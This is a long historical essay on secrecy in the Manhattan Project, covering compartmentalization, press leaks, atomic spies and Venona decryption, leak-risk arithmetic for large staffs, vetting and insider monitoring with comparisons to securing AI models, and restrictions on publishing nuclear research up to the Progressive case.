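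Feynman told this story years later and for laughs. *Feynman and the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2014) checks it against the historian Peter Galison's study of the archives. Galison's study confirms the hazard and shows that the work was longer and duller than the anecdote suggests. Feynman advised Oak Ridge engineers until September 1945 about hazards and precautions including floods, fires, wooden walls and whether to line waste tanks with cadmium. His claim that the plant "would have blown up" is probably too strong. A burst of radiation that would have killed the people nearby was more likely, as happened later in several chemical plants.

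A need-to-know rule depends on how well the people applying it understand what each person needs to know. At Oak Ridge, the officers who decided did not understand the hazard, and the chemists could not ask about it because they had never heard of it. Segrè discovered the hazard because he went to Oak Ridge for a different reason and happened to know the physics.

### A report in a safe, and two years on the wrong neutrons

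Information was already failing to reach scientists in the American programme before Groves took over in September 1942. In July 1941 the British MAUD committee reported that a uranium bomb was feasible and might be ready in about two years. It sent its minutes and reports to Lyman Briggs, who ran the American government's Uranium Committee, and heard almost nothing back. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, flew to the United States in late August, officially to discuss radar. The Nuclear Museum's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (2014) quotes Oliphant as saying he was "amazed and distressed" to find that Briggs had put the reports in his safe without showing them to his own committee. Samuel Allison, a member of that committee, was surprised to learn that Briggs had withheld them.

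Oliphant went on to lobby Fermi, Bush, Conant and Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley. Many historians credit him with finally getting the American programme moving. But the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* records that Bush had received a draft of the report in July through an office in London, so Briggs cannot have been the only obstacle. Briggs's superiors lost less time than his committee, which lost several weeks with the final report. The committee may also have lost months with the earlier minutes, since the Americans had been in touch with the British from autumn 1940.

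The committee could have learned from the report which neutrons to use. The American scientists had considered a bomb that used slow neutrons, as Fermi's reactor later did. Such a bomb would fizzle, because the heat would drive the uranium apart before much of it had split. Ord says the Americans did not consider fast neutrons for two years, until the British told them.

Ord does not blame this on secrecy, and most of the two years had passed before Briggs received the final report and locked it up. Secrecy between countries probably did contribute. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, described a practical bomb to the British government in March 1940 instead of publishing. An article in a physics journal would have corrected the Americans' mistake at once, but it might also have corrected the Germans', since the evidence suggests that they had not thought of a fast-neutron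 bomb either.

Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who conceived of the neutron chain reaction in 1933, thought the losses continued throughout the war. According to *Narratives of Manhattan Project secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2013), he and others campaigned in late 1945 on the argument that secrecy had slowed them down. Szilard believed nobody can tell in advance who will invent a better method, so the project should have given the basic facts to large groups of scientists. He thought they would have found faster and cheaper ways to separate uranium.

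The project missed a better way to enrich uranium. It abandoned centrifuges as impractical, but small teams made them work after the war with fairly minor changes, and they turned out to be about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. Ord argues that the wartime engineers settled too early on one basic design and only adjusted the details. If more people had had access to the problem, someone might have questioned that design, but the Soviet team made the same mistake, so American compartmentalization cannot be the whole reason.

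### How well the secret held in public

The project's security staff investigated more than 1,500 leaks of classified information. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) takes this figure from the project's official history, which also mentions about 100 suspected cases of espionage and 200 of sabotage. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235. Investigators traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided it was harmless.

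The worst leak appeared on 13 March 1944 in the *Cleveland Press*. John Raper, a columnist who had been on holiday in New Mexico, described a guarded "mystery city" called Los Alamos, with 5,000 or 6,000 residents, run by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. He reported local talk of tremendous explosions and wrote that mechanics there had to pass each piece of work to someone else before it was finished. He also repeated rumours that Oppenheimer was developing poison gas, or a beam that would stop the engines of German aircraft.

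Raper never mentioned an atomic bomb, but Wellerstein considers the article dangerous because a spy could have worked out from Oppenheimer's name that the secret involved theoretical physics. Security officers suspected that Raper had simply combined local gossip with an entry in *Who's Who*. Thousands of construction workers from the area had been on the site, so there was plenty of gossip.

Groves had limited means of dealing with the press. The Office of Censorship gave newspapers long lists of topics to avoid, but compliance was voluntary and the office could only rebuke offenders. It did stop *Time* magazine from running a related story. Groves considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that the columnist was in his sixties. Another national magazine hinted at the theory of implosion without breaking any rule. Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published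 information is a prime source* quotes an account, apparently from Groves's memoirs, that attributes that article to an alert reporter in another country.

Some people could deduce secret work without a leak. In early 1945 seven prominent Indian scientists, touring the United States as guests, asked to see the uranium plant in Tennessee. Alarmed officials tried to find out who had told them about it. The visitors resented the inquiry and said they had worked it out themselves, as any technically trained person might have done.

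On the day of the Nagasaki bombing, the Army released a story that called the project the war's "best-kept secret". Wellerstein argues that this was somewhat false, even leaving aside the Soviet spies. Major newspapers had printed leaks, and shortly before Hiroshima it was an open secret among Washington politicians and journalists that the Army was working on some kind of atomic weapon. He attributes much of the project's success in keeping secrets to luck, but he accepts that the news of Hiroshima genuinely surprised the captured German physicists, some of whom suspected propaganda.

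### Keeping Congress out

Project leaders worried about Congress as well as the enemy. Wellerstein argues that Germany probably could not have stopped the American project even if it had known about it, whereas members of Congress could have cut off the money or forced a public debate. Several of them, including Senator Harry Truman, noticed the new plants and the growing sums assigned to something called "Manhattan", and tried to investigate. Truman learned what the project was only in April 1945, after Roosevelt's death made him president, less than four months before the bombing of Hiroshima.

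Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman, made the most trouble. In February 1945 he wrote to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, about a rumour that scientists had persuaded Roosevelt to back a scheme for "breaking down the atom". Another rumour was that a barrel of the product could keep Berlin burning for a year. Engel found this far-fetched, and he threatened to attack the project's budget and air the rumours in public unless someone told him the truth. Stimson refused to tell him, and Engel eventually backed down.

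This is good evidence that avoiding oversight was one aim of the secrecy, though not that it was the main one. Groves also had a security reason to tell Congress as little as possible. Shortly before the bombing, a congressman discussing a spending bill mentioned the importance of the Hanford project. A newspaper reprinted the remark from the *Congressional Record* without comment, apparently to show Groves that his rules were not working. But Engel was asking for a private explanation, and refusing him made him more likely to speak publicly. The refusal makes more sense if Stimson also wanted to avoid an argument about whether to continue the project.

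### Bohr's objection

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, escaped from Nazi-occupied Denmark and joined the project as an adviser under the name Nicholas Baker. He believed on principle that science should be open and rise above national disputes, and the bomb gave him a more urgent reason to favour openness. In a top-secret memorandum of July 1944, he argued that relying on continued secrecy was a mistake and that the danger called for openness between countries. He later argued that only a free exchange of information could prevent a nuclear arms race.

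Bohr raised his concerns with Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, but persuaded neither. Churchill thought him "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Bohr had more success with Oppenheimer and other scientists at Los Alamos. Edward Teller reached a similar view. In July 1945 he declined to sign Szilard's petition against using the bomb because he did not think it his place to object, but he told Szilard that he felt entitled to oppose secrecy about the broad issues.

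Bohr's proposal depended on the Soviet Union responding in kind. Rindzevičiūtė doubts that the Soviet Union would have supported international control of atomic weapons so early, given Stalin's paranoia and Soviet scientists' commitment to matching the United States. Bohr was right that secrecy would not prevent an arms race, but nobody can show that openness would have prevented one.

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the attempts to place atomic energy under international control between 1944 and 1951. They find that secrecy harmed decisions inside the American government, largely because it gave so much power to Groves. He could win an argument by pointing out that his opponents did not know what he knew. In late 1944 and early 1945, Bush, Conant and Szilard all thought that the Soviet Union could find good uranium ore and build a bomb fairly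 quickly. The project's information rules kept them from making that case effectively. Groves's belief in a long American monopoly prevailed, and Truman still held that belief in early 1946.

Secrecy also kept military planners from knowing the size of the atomic stockpile. In January 1946 a planning committee chose 17 Soviet cities as targets and assumed that it would need 196 atomic bombs, half of them in reserve. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. None of the bases the bombers were to fly from had the pits needed for loading atomic bombs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff complained officially that Groves was withholding intelligence from them.

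The evidence about trust between countries is thinner. Zaidi and Dafoe say only that secrecy "may have contributed" to mistrust between the United States and the Soviet Union, and possibly between the United States and Britain. They think international control would have failed anyway for several other reasons, including conflicting American and Soviet interests around the world. They also acknowledge that secrecy sometimes helps diplomacy by letting leaders make offers that a hostile public would punish.

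### Did speed and surprise require it?

The project's official history gave two practical reasons for secrecy. Less publicity would make it harder for the enemy to learn about the project and would increase the element of surprise. Groves also thought that compartmentalization saved time, because people stuck to their own work. Most of Zaidi and Dafoe's examples of bad decisions date from after the war, when surprise no longer mattered, so they are weak evidence against this defence of wartime secrecy.

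Keeping Congress out probably did save time, since a public debate could have delayed the factories or stopped them. It is harder to show that dividing up the staff saved time. Los Alamos had the hardest scientific problems and the freest discussion, and it produced two working bomb designs in little more than two years. A history quoted in Gizmodo's *Secrets of the Manhattan Project Were Leaked* concludes that the measures needed to finish the bomb sooner, such as building huge plants and the towns to go with them, tended to weaken security.

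The Army could keep the bomb secret from Japan without hiding from the chemists at Oak Ridge how neutrons behave in water. Feynman explained this to the chemists in the spring of 1944, and the bomb still surprised Japan in August 1945.

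## Screening staff and detecting spies

Compartmentalization limits how much a disloyal employee can give away, but a programme still has to decide whom to employ. The Manhattan Project opened its staff's mail and listened to their telephone calls. Yet in *Why spy?*, Wellerstein (2015) points out that Groves's security officers caught no spies at Los Alamos, where at least four were working.

### Clearing people in wartime

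Clearance was mostly a search of records. Applicants filled in a questionnaire and gave their fingerprints, and investigators checked police and FBI files for crimes or suspicious associations. The FBI probably did not do this rigorously for everyone employed at the project's peak, although AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) claims it did. The FBI shared responsibility for finding spies with Army intelligence, with which it was on bad terms, and hundreds of thousands of construction workers came and went. Groves told Congress after the war that his security staff had concentrated on careless talk rather than disloyalty.

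Sometimes officials knew about a risk and accepted it. In July 1943 Groves ordered his officers to clear Oppenheimer, whatever they had on file about his Communist associations, because the project could not do without him. *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) describes how British officials also cleared many scientists with communist sympathies whom they would have turned away in peacetime. The Soviet Union was then an ally, and rejecting these scientists would have lost Britain a good part of the available talent.

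Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and Communist who had fled the Nazis. In 1941 Rudolf Peierls wanted him for bomb research at Birmingham. The British police had a Gestapo report on Fuchs's politics but thought it might be biased. When MI5, Britain's domestic security service, asked about him, Birmingham's chief constable replied that Fuchs had not come to adverse notice and that Peierls vouched for him. Coldspur's *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)* adds that officials told Peierls to tell Fuchs "as little as possible", and that Fuchs received full clearance months after he started work.

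Fuchs went to the United States in 1943 with a British team. Groves accepted him because the British mission said the British security service had cleared every member. When Fuchs came back for a visit in 1947, the Atomic Energy Commission approved him within 16 days of a letter from a British office in Washington. The American approvals therefore relied on a British clearance, and that clearance had relied partly on a professor who was short of staff.

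Even when investigators found a spy, they could not always make an arrest. The FBI watched Arthur Adams, a Soviet military intelligence officer, meet Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the project in Chicago. A secret search of Adams's New York apartment in 1944 found notes on experiments at Oak Ridge. But a trial would have revealed that the project existed. The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* recounts that the authorities never arrested either man, and that Adams escaped to the Soviet Union.

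### Six spies

| Spy | Position | What he passed | How he came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Senior theorist, New York and Los Alamos | Implosion design; data on separating uranium | Decrypted cables, 1949; confessed in 1950 |
| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist, Los Alamos | Implosion design; data on separating uranium | Decrypted cables; the public learned in 1995 |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist, Los Alamos | Details of the explosive charges; part of the trigger | His courier named him, 1950 |
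| Alan Nunn May | British physicist, Canada | Reactor data; 162 micrograms of uranium-235 | Soviet defector, 1945; confessed in 1946 |
| George Koval | Army technician, Oak Ridge and Dayton, Ohio | Poorly documented | Russia honoured him publicly in 2007 |
| Oscar Seborer | Army technician, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos | Unknown; he worked on the detonating circuit | FBI informant, 1954–55; the public learned in 2019 |

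Most of these spies acted out of conviction. Fuchs had been a Communist activist as a student in Germany. In his confession he said he kept his friendships and his spying in separate mental compartments, which he called a "controlled schizophrenia". He later took money from the KGB, the Soviet security service, and told his courier he did so to prove his loyalty.

Hall had graduated from Harvard at 18. In 1944, at 19, he approached a Soviet representative in New York and said that the Soviet Union should not have to face blackmail by a country with a monopoly on the bomb. Wellerstein suspects that Hall was also motivated by a clever teenager's ego.

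Greenglass spied for his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, who ran a ring of Communist engineers. Nunn May was a Communist too. Koval, the only professional spy among them, was born in Iowa and emigrated to the Soviet Union with his family. Soviet military intelligence trained him and sent him back to the United States.

Seborer's case shows how long a spy could go undetected. Klehr and Haynes (2019) pieced it together in *Project SOLO and the Seborers* from a few dozen pages among tens of thousands in FBI files. Seborer came from a family of New York Communists, and his contact was his brother's friend Isidore Needleman, a lawyer for the Soviet trading company in New York. After the war Seborer worked on sonar for the Navy. His commanding officer tried to remove him as a security risk in 1949, but a review board asked for more evidence and the laboratory decided to keep him. Those involved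 were worried about his Communist associations but did not suspect him of espionage.

Seborer sailed for Europe with his brother Stuart in July 1951 and ended up in Moscow. The FBI learned of his spying only when Needleman, anxious for news of the brothers, confided in Jack Childs, a fellow Communist who was an FBI informant. Needleman wrote on a slip of paper that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb", then burned the slip. The FBI could not question people openly without making Needleman suspicious of Childs, who was one of its best sources. Seborer died in Moscow in 2015.

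How much Seborer gave away is disputed. A 1947 KGB message described his group as hardly used, but the Soviet government awarded him a medal in 1964, and he may have worked earlier for military intelligence. In January 2020 *The New York Times* reported that he had probably known more than the other three spies at Los Alamos. Carr (2020), in *Oscar Seborer*, rejects this. Seborer helped develop the electronics that fired all the detonators at once, but this work would have taught him nothing about enriching uranium or making plutonium, and little about the physics of the explosion. Carr ranks him with Greenglass and well below Fuchs, who attended meetings across the whole laboratory and had helped design a uranium plant.

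Carr argues convincingly about what Seborer needed for his job, but less convincingly about what he could have read, because the laboratory let people leave safes open as long as an authorised person was watching, and its filing cabinets were easy to steal from.

### Why two copies of the design mattered

Moscow received the implosion design from both Fuchs and Hall, and Soviet scientists copied it for their first bomb. They could not have been sure that a report from only one spy was genuine. Cook writes in *Radioactive Leak* that in 1941 Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, thought the first reports of British and American atomic research were probably a trick to lure the Soviet Union into an expensive dead end. Beria later supervised the Soviet bomb project, whose leaders had reason to fear execution if the first test failed.

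A second source made it much less likely that the Americans had planted a false design, because they would have had to supply matching forgeries through two men who used different couriers. Soviet scientists still checked the data and repeated much of the work, so historians disagree about how many years espionage saved them, but it certainly reduced their uncertainty about whether the design would work.

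### The spy who did not exist

Older accounts often include another spy at Los Alamos, code-named Perseus. The Independent's *Secrets, lies and Russia's atomic spies*, for example, treats him as a real but unidentified agent. The story came from KGB officers, who began publishing memoirs and articles in the early 1990s. They described a senior physicist who had worked with Fermi in Chicago from the start and then with Oppenheimer at Los Alamos.

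Klehr and Haynes write that "there was no Perseus." They think Russian intelligence invented him to protect Hall, who was still alive and had not been publicly exposed. The KGB officers took parts of Hall's story, including his code name, Mlad, and added details that could not fit him, since Hall had never worked in Chicago and was a junior scientist without an advanced degree. In 1995 the US government released decrypted Soviet cables that pointed to Hall as Mlad, and most specialists stopped looking for Perseus.

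In 2015 Wellerstein still thought Perseus could have been a hoax, a mistranslation or a real person. Seborer's exposure in 2019 did not revive the theory, because he was an Army technician with a different code name, Godsend.

### How Venona exposed Fuchs but not Hall in court

The decrypted cables came from Venona, a US Army codebreaking programme that began in 1943. Soviet clerks turned each message into digits with a codebook. They then added a random digit from a pad to each one and kept only the last digit of the sum, so that 7 + 8 became 5. The cipher is unbreakable if clerks use each page of the pad only once, because the resulting digits could stand for any message of the same length, depending on the page. But Haynes and Klehr (2017), in *Venona*, explain that analysts comparing thousands of cables discovered that some pages had duplicates, so clerks had enciphered different messages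 with the same random digits.

Write P₁ and P₂ for two coded messages, K for the random digits and C₁ and C₂ for the cables that went out. Then

C₁ − C₂ = (P₁ + K) − (P₂ + K) = P₁ − P₂

The random digits cancel, leaving the difference between two messages in ordinary code. Common words produce patterns in that difference that a patient analyst can find. The analysts then had to reconstruct the codebook, largely by guessing meanings from context. They read their first messages in 1946.

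Several cables from the second half of 1944 concerned a source on the British team in the United States, code-named Rest and later Charles. In an internal history for the National Security Agency (NSA), which took over the codebreaking programme, Benson (1995) dates the identification of the source as Fuchs to 25 August 1949. The analysts had broken most of the relevant cables in the previous two years. The Soviet Union tested its copy of the implosion bomb four days after Fuchs was identified.

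The cables narrowed the search but did not conclusively identify the spy. MI5's main suspects were Fuchs and Peierls, and it tapped both men's telephones. The National Archives, which holds the British files, notes that the investigation found no evidence of Fuchs's spying and that the case rested entirely on his confession. Fuchs at first denied everything to MI5's interrogator, James Skardon, who had let him believe that he might keep his job if he confessed. Fuchs confessed about a month later. His trial on 1 March 1950 lasted an hour and a half, and the judge gave him the maximum sentence of 14 years.

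The FBI arrested Fuchs's courier, Harry Gold, that May, and he confessed. Gold had also collected material from Greenglass, who led investigators to Rosenberg. Soviet intelligence had made a serious mistake by using one courier for both sources.

Soviet intelligence had been more careful with Hall, whose courier was Lona Cohen. Gold knew nothing about Hall, and Cohen had vanished from New York with her husband in June 1950. The FBI was fairly sure of Hall's guilt, but he did not confess when agents questioned him.

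The remaining evidence was the cables, which prosecutors could not use. Hatch (2022) explains in *Venona* that the Army had shared them with the FBI only on condition that they never appear as evidence in court. The cables might not have secured a conviction anyway. The Nation's *Cables Coming in From the Cold* quotes a 1956 memorandum by Alan Belmont, a senior FBI official, who warned that a judge might exclude them as hearsay. They were also full of gaps, and their code names made it easy to identify the wrong person. Antenna was Julius Rosenberg, but the FBI had once matched the name to Joseph Weichbrod, who was about the right age, had worked in the right place and was married to a woman named Ethel.

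The ban on using the cables in court did little to keep Venona secret from Moscow. Benson records that the Soviet agent William Weisband worked at the codebreaking centre and that Kim Philby, a Soviet agent in British intelligence, visited it as a liaison officer. Both presumably reported what they saw. The Soviet government probably knew more about Venona than any American judge did by the time the FBI questioned Hall. Hall remained free until he died in 1999.

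### The arithmetic of a large staff

Suppose that each of n employees has an independent probability p of leaking. The chance that nobody leaks is (1 − p)ⁿ, so

P(at least one leak) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1,000 people each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking, the chance that at least one of them leaks is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The expected number of leakers is exactly one, but the chance of a leak is below 100 percent because the number who leak could also be zero or more than one.

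| People with access | Chance of a leak if p = 1 in 1,000 | Chance of a leak if p = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |

To keep the overall risk of a leak at 10 percent with 1,000 people, an employer would need each person's chance of leaking to be no more than about 1 in 9,500. With a workforce as large as the Manhattan Project's at its peak, it would have to be about 1 in 1.2 million. No background check can establish that anyone's risk is that low. The assumed rate of 1 in 1,000 is not especially pessimistic. Los Alamos had four known spies among a couple of thousand people, or about 1 in 500.

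The model treats people as independent, but the atomic spies were not. Greenglass spied for his brother-in-law, Seborer had two brothers in his group, and Fuchs's sister helped him keep in touch with his courier. If the 1,000 employees were 500 pairs who always acted together, and each pair had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking, the chance of any leak would fall to 39 percent. The expected number of leakers would still be one, because every leak would involve two people. Shared beliefs have a similar effect on a larger scale, because a cause that becomes popular among physicists raises the risk for many of them at once.

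The model also treats all leaks as equal. A bricklayer who described the fence at Los Alamos and a theorist who described implosion would each count as one leaker, though the theorist would do far more damage. The value of p also varies between people and over time. Spy recruiters look for people with good access, the risk accumulates with each year of employment, and people behave differently when they expect to be caught. The formula is most useful for showing how quickly the risk grows with the number of people who have access.

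### Vetting, monitoring and what they cost

After Fuchs's conviction, the British government introduced positive vetting for about 1,000 sensitive posts. Officials had previously looked mainly for damaging information already on file, but now they actively investigated whether a person was reliable.

Vetting of this kind might well have kept out Fuchs, Hall and Nunn May, whose politics were fairly well known. It would also have kept out many loyal people, and suspicion often fell on the wrong group. Henry Arnold, the security officer at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, distrusted foreign-born scientists because he thought they had grown up with different moral standards. Yet five of the six spies in the table were born in the country they betrayed or in an allied English-speaking one, and Fuchs was the only exception. Arnold did raise concerns about Fuchs, and MI5 watched him for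 several months in 1947, but it found nothing because he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts. In 1948 Harwell dismissed three junior researchers for their Communist connections, while Fuchs stayed on as head of theoretical physics.

Kassimeris and Price describe the reaction to Fuchs's arrest as close to panic. MI5 pressed Fuchs's friend and superior, Herbert Skinner, not to visit his seriously ill father-in-law in New York, and Harwell moved some theorists to administrative jobs. Brian Flowers, who succeeded Fuchs, called the affair a "dreadful morale breaker".

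Suspicion could also drive scientists to work for a rival country. Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist at Harwell, defected to the Soviet Union in 1950 and later blamed the pressure of vetting. He may have been a spy, but neither MI5 nor the FBI found conclusive evidence. The United States deported the Chinese-born rocket engineer Qian Xuesen on unproven allegations, and he went on to build missiles for China.

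In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the NSA, copied many secret documents and gave them to journalists. Anne Neuberger, who became the NSA's chief risk officer afterwards, told AI Frontiers that the agency had to accept that "trusted insiders could pose real threats". The NSA began requiring two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks and decisions involving sensitive data. It also monitored staff for unusual behaviour and had independent auditors look for breaches of the rules.

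Two-person approval is meant to stop one disloyal employee from acting alone. If one employee in 1,000 is disloyal, the chance that two chosen at random are both disloyal is one in a million. In practice the protection is weaker, because a spy can deceive an honest colleague and busy people sign things without reading them. The rule works best against someone copying files in bulk, as Snowden did. It would have done little to stop Fuchs, who had worked out some of the secrets himself and could write them down at home.

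Monitoring has a different weakness. Because spies are rare, even an accurate system can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose that 10 people in a staff of 10,000 are disloyal, and that a monitoring system correctly flags nine of them but also flags 1 percent of everyone else. Investigators would have about 109 suspects, 100 of them innocent. That may be tolerable if being flagged means a short, private conversation, but it is much worse if it means losing a clearance, as it often did in the 1950s.

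People who intend to report wrongdoing are especially likely to be wrongly suspected because, like spies, they may read files outside their own work and keep copies. In the years after the war, MI5 tapped the office telephones of two British associations in which scientists debated nuclear policy. Some members were Communists, but scientists of every political persuasion were worried about the bomb. Screening can also clear someone who is guilty. In 1949 an American general dropped proceedings against Stuart Seborer because all the accusations were anonymous and people who knew him had vouched for him. The decision was fair, but Klehr and Haynes's evidence suggests that it let a member of a spy ring keep his job.

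Strict controls also make it harder to hire people. AI Frontiers reports that a standard US government background check can take months or years, and that by one measure nearly half of leading AI researchers are originally from China. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, predicted that top engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead.

Sella Nevo, the lead author of a RAND report on protecting AI models, replied that only the small groups with direct access to the most sensitive material would face the harshest rules. Cutting the number of people with access from 1,000 to 100 would also reduce the chance of a leak from 63 percent to under 10 percent, even if nobody became more trustworthy. But it would leave fewer people to notice a mistake, as Segrè did at Oak Ridge.

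## Restricting publication and deciding what to release

Background checks and badges apply only to people a programme employs. When news of fission reached the United States in January 1939, the physicists who understood its military uses worked at universities and could publish whatever they liked, so any secrecy had to be voluntary. Leo Szilard set about organising it. Fermi later recalled that secrecy "was not started by generals, was not started by security officers", but by physicists, and that Szilard was mostly responsible (quoted in Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*).

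### Szilard's campaign

For years after he thought of the chain reaction in 1933, Szilard told few people about it, and he transferred his patent application to the British Navy to keep it secret. The discovery of fission made the idea much more obvious. Szilard meant to warn Fermi and Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a team in Paris, but a bad cold delayed him. Ord records that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer all thought of a fission chain reaction within about a week of one another.

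Fermi reluctantly agreed to keep quiet, but Joliot-Curie's team decided to publish. Their articles appeared in *Nature* on 18 March and 22 April 1939, and the April one reported that each fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. After the first article Fermi saw no point in waiting, and his group at Columbia University published too. On 29 April *The New York Times* discussed the possibility of large fission explosions. German officials held a secret meeting on fission the same day, and a project in the war office began immediately afterwards.

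Voluntary secrecy fails as soon as one group publishes. If four groups have the same result and each has an 80 percent chance of withholding it, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. Ord points out that Fermi and Joliot-Curie also had a conflict of interest, because scientists want credit for their discoveries. American journals later addressed this by recording the date a paper arrived and holding the paper until after the war. The discoverers of plutonium submitted their result in January 1941 and kept their priority, although it did not appear until 1946.

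Szilard had more success in 1940, when he persuaded Fermi not to publish his measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. The figure was low enough that a reactor could use graphite to slow its neutrons without losing too many. German physicists made a similar measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Arvin Quist, who wrote a history of classification for Oak Ridge, thought that the German programme might have gone very differently if its scientists had seen Fermi's figure. Some historians are less sure, because at least one German physicist suspected that impurities had spoiled the measurement, and Army officials decided that pure enough graphite would cost too much.

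| Finding | Published or withheld | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrons released per fission (Paris, 1939) | Published | Germany started a secret project within days |
| How graphite and heavy water slow neutrons (Soviet Union) | Published | Countries that lacked the result apparently missed it |
| How little graphite absorbs neutrons (New York, 1940) | Withheld | German scientists gave up on graphite |
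| Neptunium, which decays into plutonium (Berkeley, 1940) | Published | Soviet scientists noticed three years later |
| The idea of a plutonium bomb (Louis Turner, 1940) | Withheld | Soviet spies reported it in 1943 |

When nobody abroad knew why a result mattered, publishing it evidently did less damage than Szilard feared. Soviet scientists paid attention to the neptunium article only after their spies had told them about plutonium.

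The lack of published research could itself suggest that the Americans were working on fission in secret. Georgi Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes fissions spontaneously, searched foreign journals in early 1942 for reactions to his work. He found almost nothing on fission, and the leading American physicists had disappeared from the journals. That April he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. (Ord dates the Soviet realisation to 1940, but American journals were still printing important fission research that year, including the neptunium article.) Moscow also had other sources. A spy in London had sent a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, so the missing papers mainly supported what Soviet intelligence already knew. Ord doubts that the Americans could realistically have hidden the gap.

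### The Smyth Report

The bombing of Hiroshima in the summer of 1945 gave Groves a different problem, because it revealed what Ord considers one of the most important secrets, that a bomb was feasible at all. Governments no longer risked spending a fortune on a bomb project and getting nothing, since they now knew that enough money and effort would produce a weapon. The Soviet Union expanded its programme at once.

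Groves also expected many of his scientists to go back to their universities and talk. He had commissioned Henry Smyth to write a public account of the project, and the government released it on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. The report described isotope separation, reactors and plutonium production but left out implosion. It set a clear limit on what scientists could discuss, and anyone who went beyond it could face prosecution. Smyth also justified publication in his preface by arguing that citizens would have to decide what to do about nuclear weapons and could not decide wisely without information.

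Groves and his scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, had written rules for what Smyth could include. A fact had to help readers understand the project or be useful to American scientists. It also had to be harmless or easy to find out. They counted a fact as easy to find out if competent scientists already knew or could deduce it, or if a group of 15, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. Unlike a list of forbidden subjects, this test took account of how long secrecy would keep a fact from others. Smyth could include most of the physics but had to leave out most of the chemistry and engineering, which helped give the public the impression that the bomb was mainly the work of physicists.

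One sentence that should have been cut got through. It mentioned reactor poisoning, which had surprised the engineers at Hanford in September 1944. Their first large reactor started up, lost power within hours and then revived by itself. Some fission products decay into xenon-135, which absorbs slow neutrons with a cross section of more than two million barns. As the xenon builds up, it can stop the chain reaction. It then decays, with a half-life of about nine hours, and the reaction can start again. The engineers overcame the problem by loading more uranium, for which they had fortunately left room.

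The editors removed the sentence before the second release. According to Ord, Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line within months and found the discrepancy, which alerted them to the importance of poisoning. They might have overlooked the sentence if it had stayed in. Without the warning, they would presumably have discovered the problem as the Americans did, when starting up a large reactor, so the mistake probably spared them a redesign and some lost time.

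### Restricted Data and the hydrogen bomb article

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government much stronger powers. Ordinarily, information becomes classified when an official decides it should be, and it usually comes from the government. The Act defined Restricted Data as "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", along with data on making fissile material and using it for power, unless the Atomic Energy Commission had cleared the data for publication. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is classified without an official's decision. Read literally, the law would cover an idea that a student with no security clearance worked out at home.

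In 1950 the Commission objected to an article on the hydrogen bomb that Hans Bethe had written for *Scientific American*. The magazine made cuts, and officials supervised the burning of 3,000 copies already printed. Because the publisher complied, no court had to decide whether the Commission could have compelled it to.

In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to secrets. He had read encyclopedias and other open sources, toured weapons plants and interviewed scientists, and he wanted to show that secrecy was keeping the public out of debates about nuclear weapons. The Energy Department, which had inherited the Commission's weapons work, said that the article contained Restricted Data, but the magazine did not give in. The department's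 lawyers argued that public facts could become secret when combined in the right way.

On 26 March 1979 Judge Robert Warren issued an injunction against publication. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, since a country would still need a large industrial effort to build the weapon. But he thought that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war, after which nobody would have any rights to protect, and that this risk outweighed the serious damage to freedom of speech if he wrongly silenced the magazine. This reasoning would justify suppressing almost any information that somebody can link to a catastrophe, unless the judge also asks how likely publication is to lead to the catastrophe and whether an injunction would prevent that.

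A researcher for *The Progressive*'s defence soon found, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, a report with detailed information on hydrogen bombs that had been left there by mistake. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California who collected public information about nuclear weapons, set out much of the same material in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. A Madison newspaper printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

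The government said it dropped the case because Hansen's letter had made the injunction pointless. It may also have been afraid of losing, because an appeal court had heard the arguments only a few days earlier. By withdrawing, it avoided a ruling on whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional, and no higher court has settled the question since. The lawsuit also showed readers that Morland's account was broadly right, although he had some details wrong. Without the lawsuit, the article would have been one amateur's theory in a magazine with a small circulation.

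### The NSA and public-key cryptography

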